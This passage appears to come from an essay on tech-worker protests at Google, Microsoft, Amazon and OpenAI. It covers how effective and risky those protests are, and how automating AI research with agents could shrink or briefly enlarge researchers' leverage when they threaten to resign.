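Abdalla searched American newspapers for protests, leaks, lawsuits and other actions by Google and Microsoft workers, and found 153. They peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, which could be due to more dismissals or to newspapers losing interest. Eight current and former employees also helped to assess possible tactics, and the ones they considered more effective tended to be the ones they considered riskier, with a correlation of 0.58. These are opinions rather than measured results, but if they are right, more effective protests also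 tend to put workers' jobs at greater risk.

Many staff have signed anonymously, including those behind the Amazon and Microsoft letters about AI at work. Anonymity protects them, but it also weakens any threat to leave, because managers can't tell whether they need the people who signed.

The job market has also weakened many workers' position. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with 44 American tech workers who organise colleagues, describes unstable workplaces where workers have few ways to hold employers to ethical standards. OnLabor, a labour law blog, suggests that unions may work better than informal groups, whose members have little protection against retaliation.

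Researchers at frontier companies seem to have kept leverage that other technology workers have lost. From 2018 to 2020, three of the nine staff campaigns in the table succeeded, all at Google. Since 2021, one of the four aimed at Google, Amazon or Microsoft alone has succeeded, and that success owed more to the Guardian than to protest. All four aimed at OpenAI or its president succeeded, though the letter asking Google and OpenAI to stand together failed.

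Automating AI research could take away the leverage that researchers have when they threaten to resign. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers leave. The company loses about a fifth of its research if people do all of it, but it may lose only 2% if AI agents do 90% and the remaining staff can supervise them.

For a time, though, automation could have the opposite effect. If each researcher directs agents that nobody else understands, the same 20 resignations could stop a fifth of the agents' work as well as the researchers' own. A few people in the right jobs might then have more influence than thousands had in 2018, until the company learns to run its research without them.
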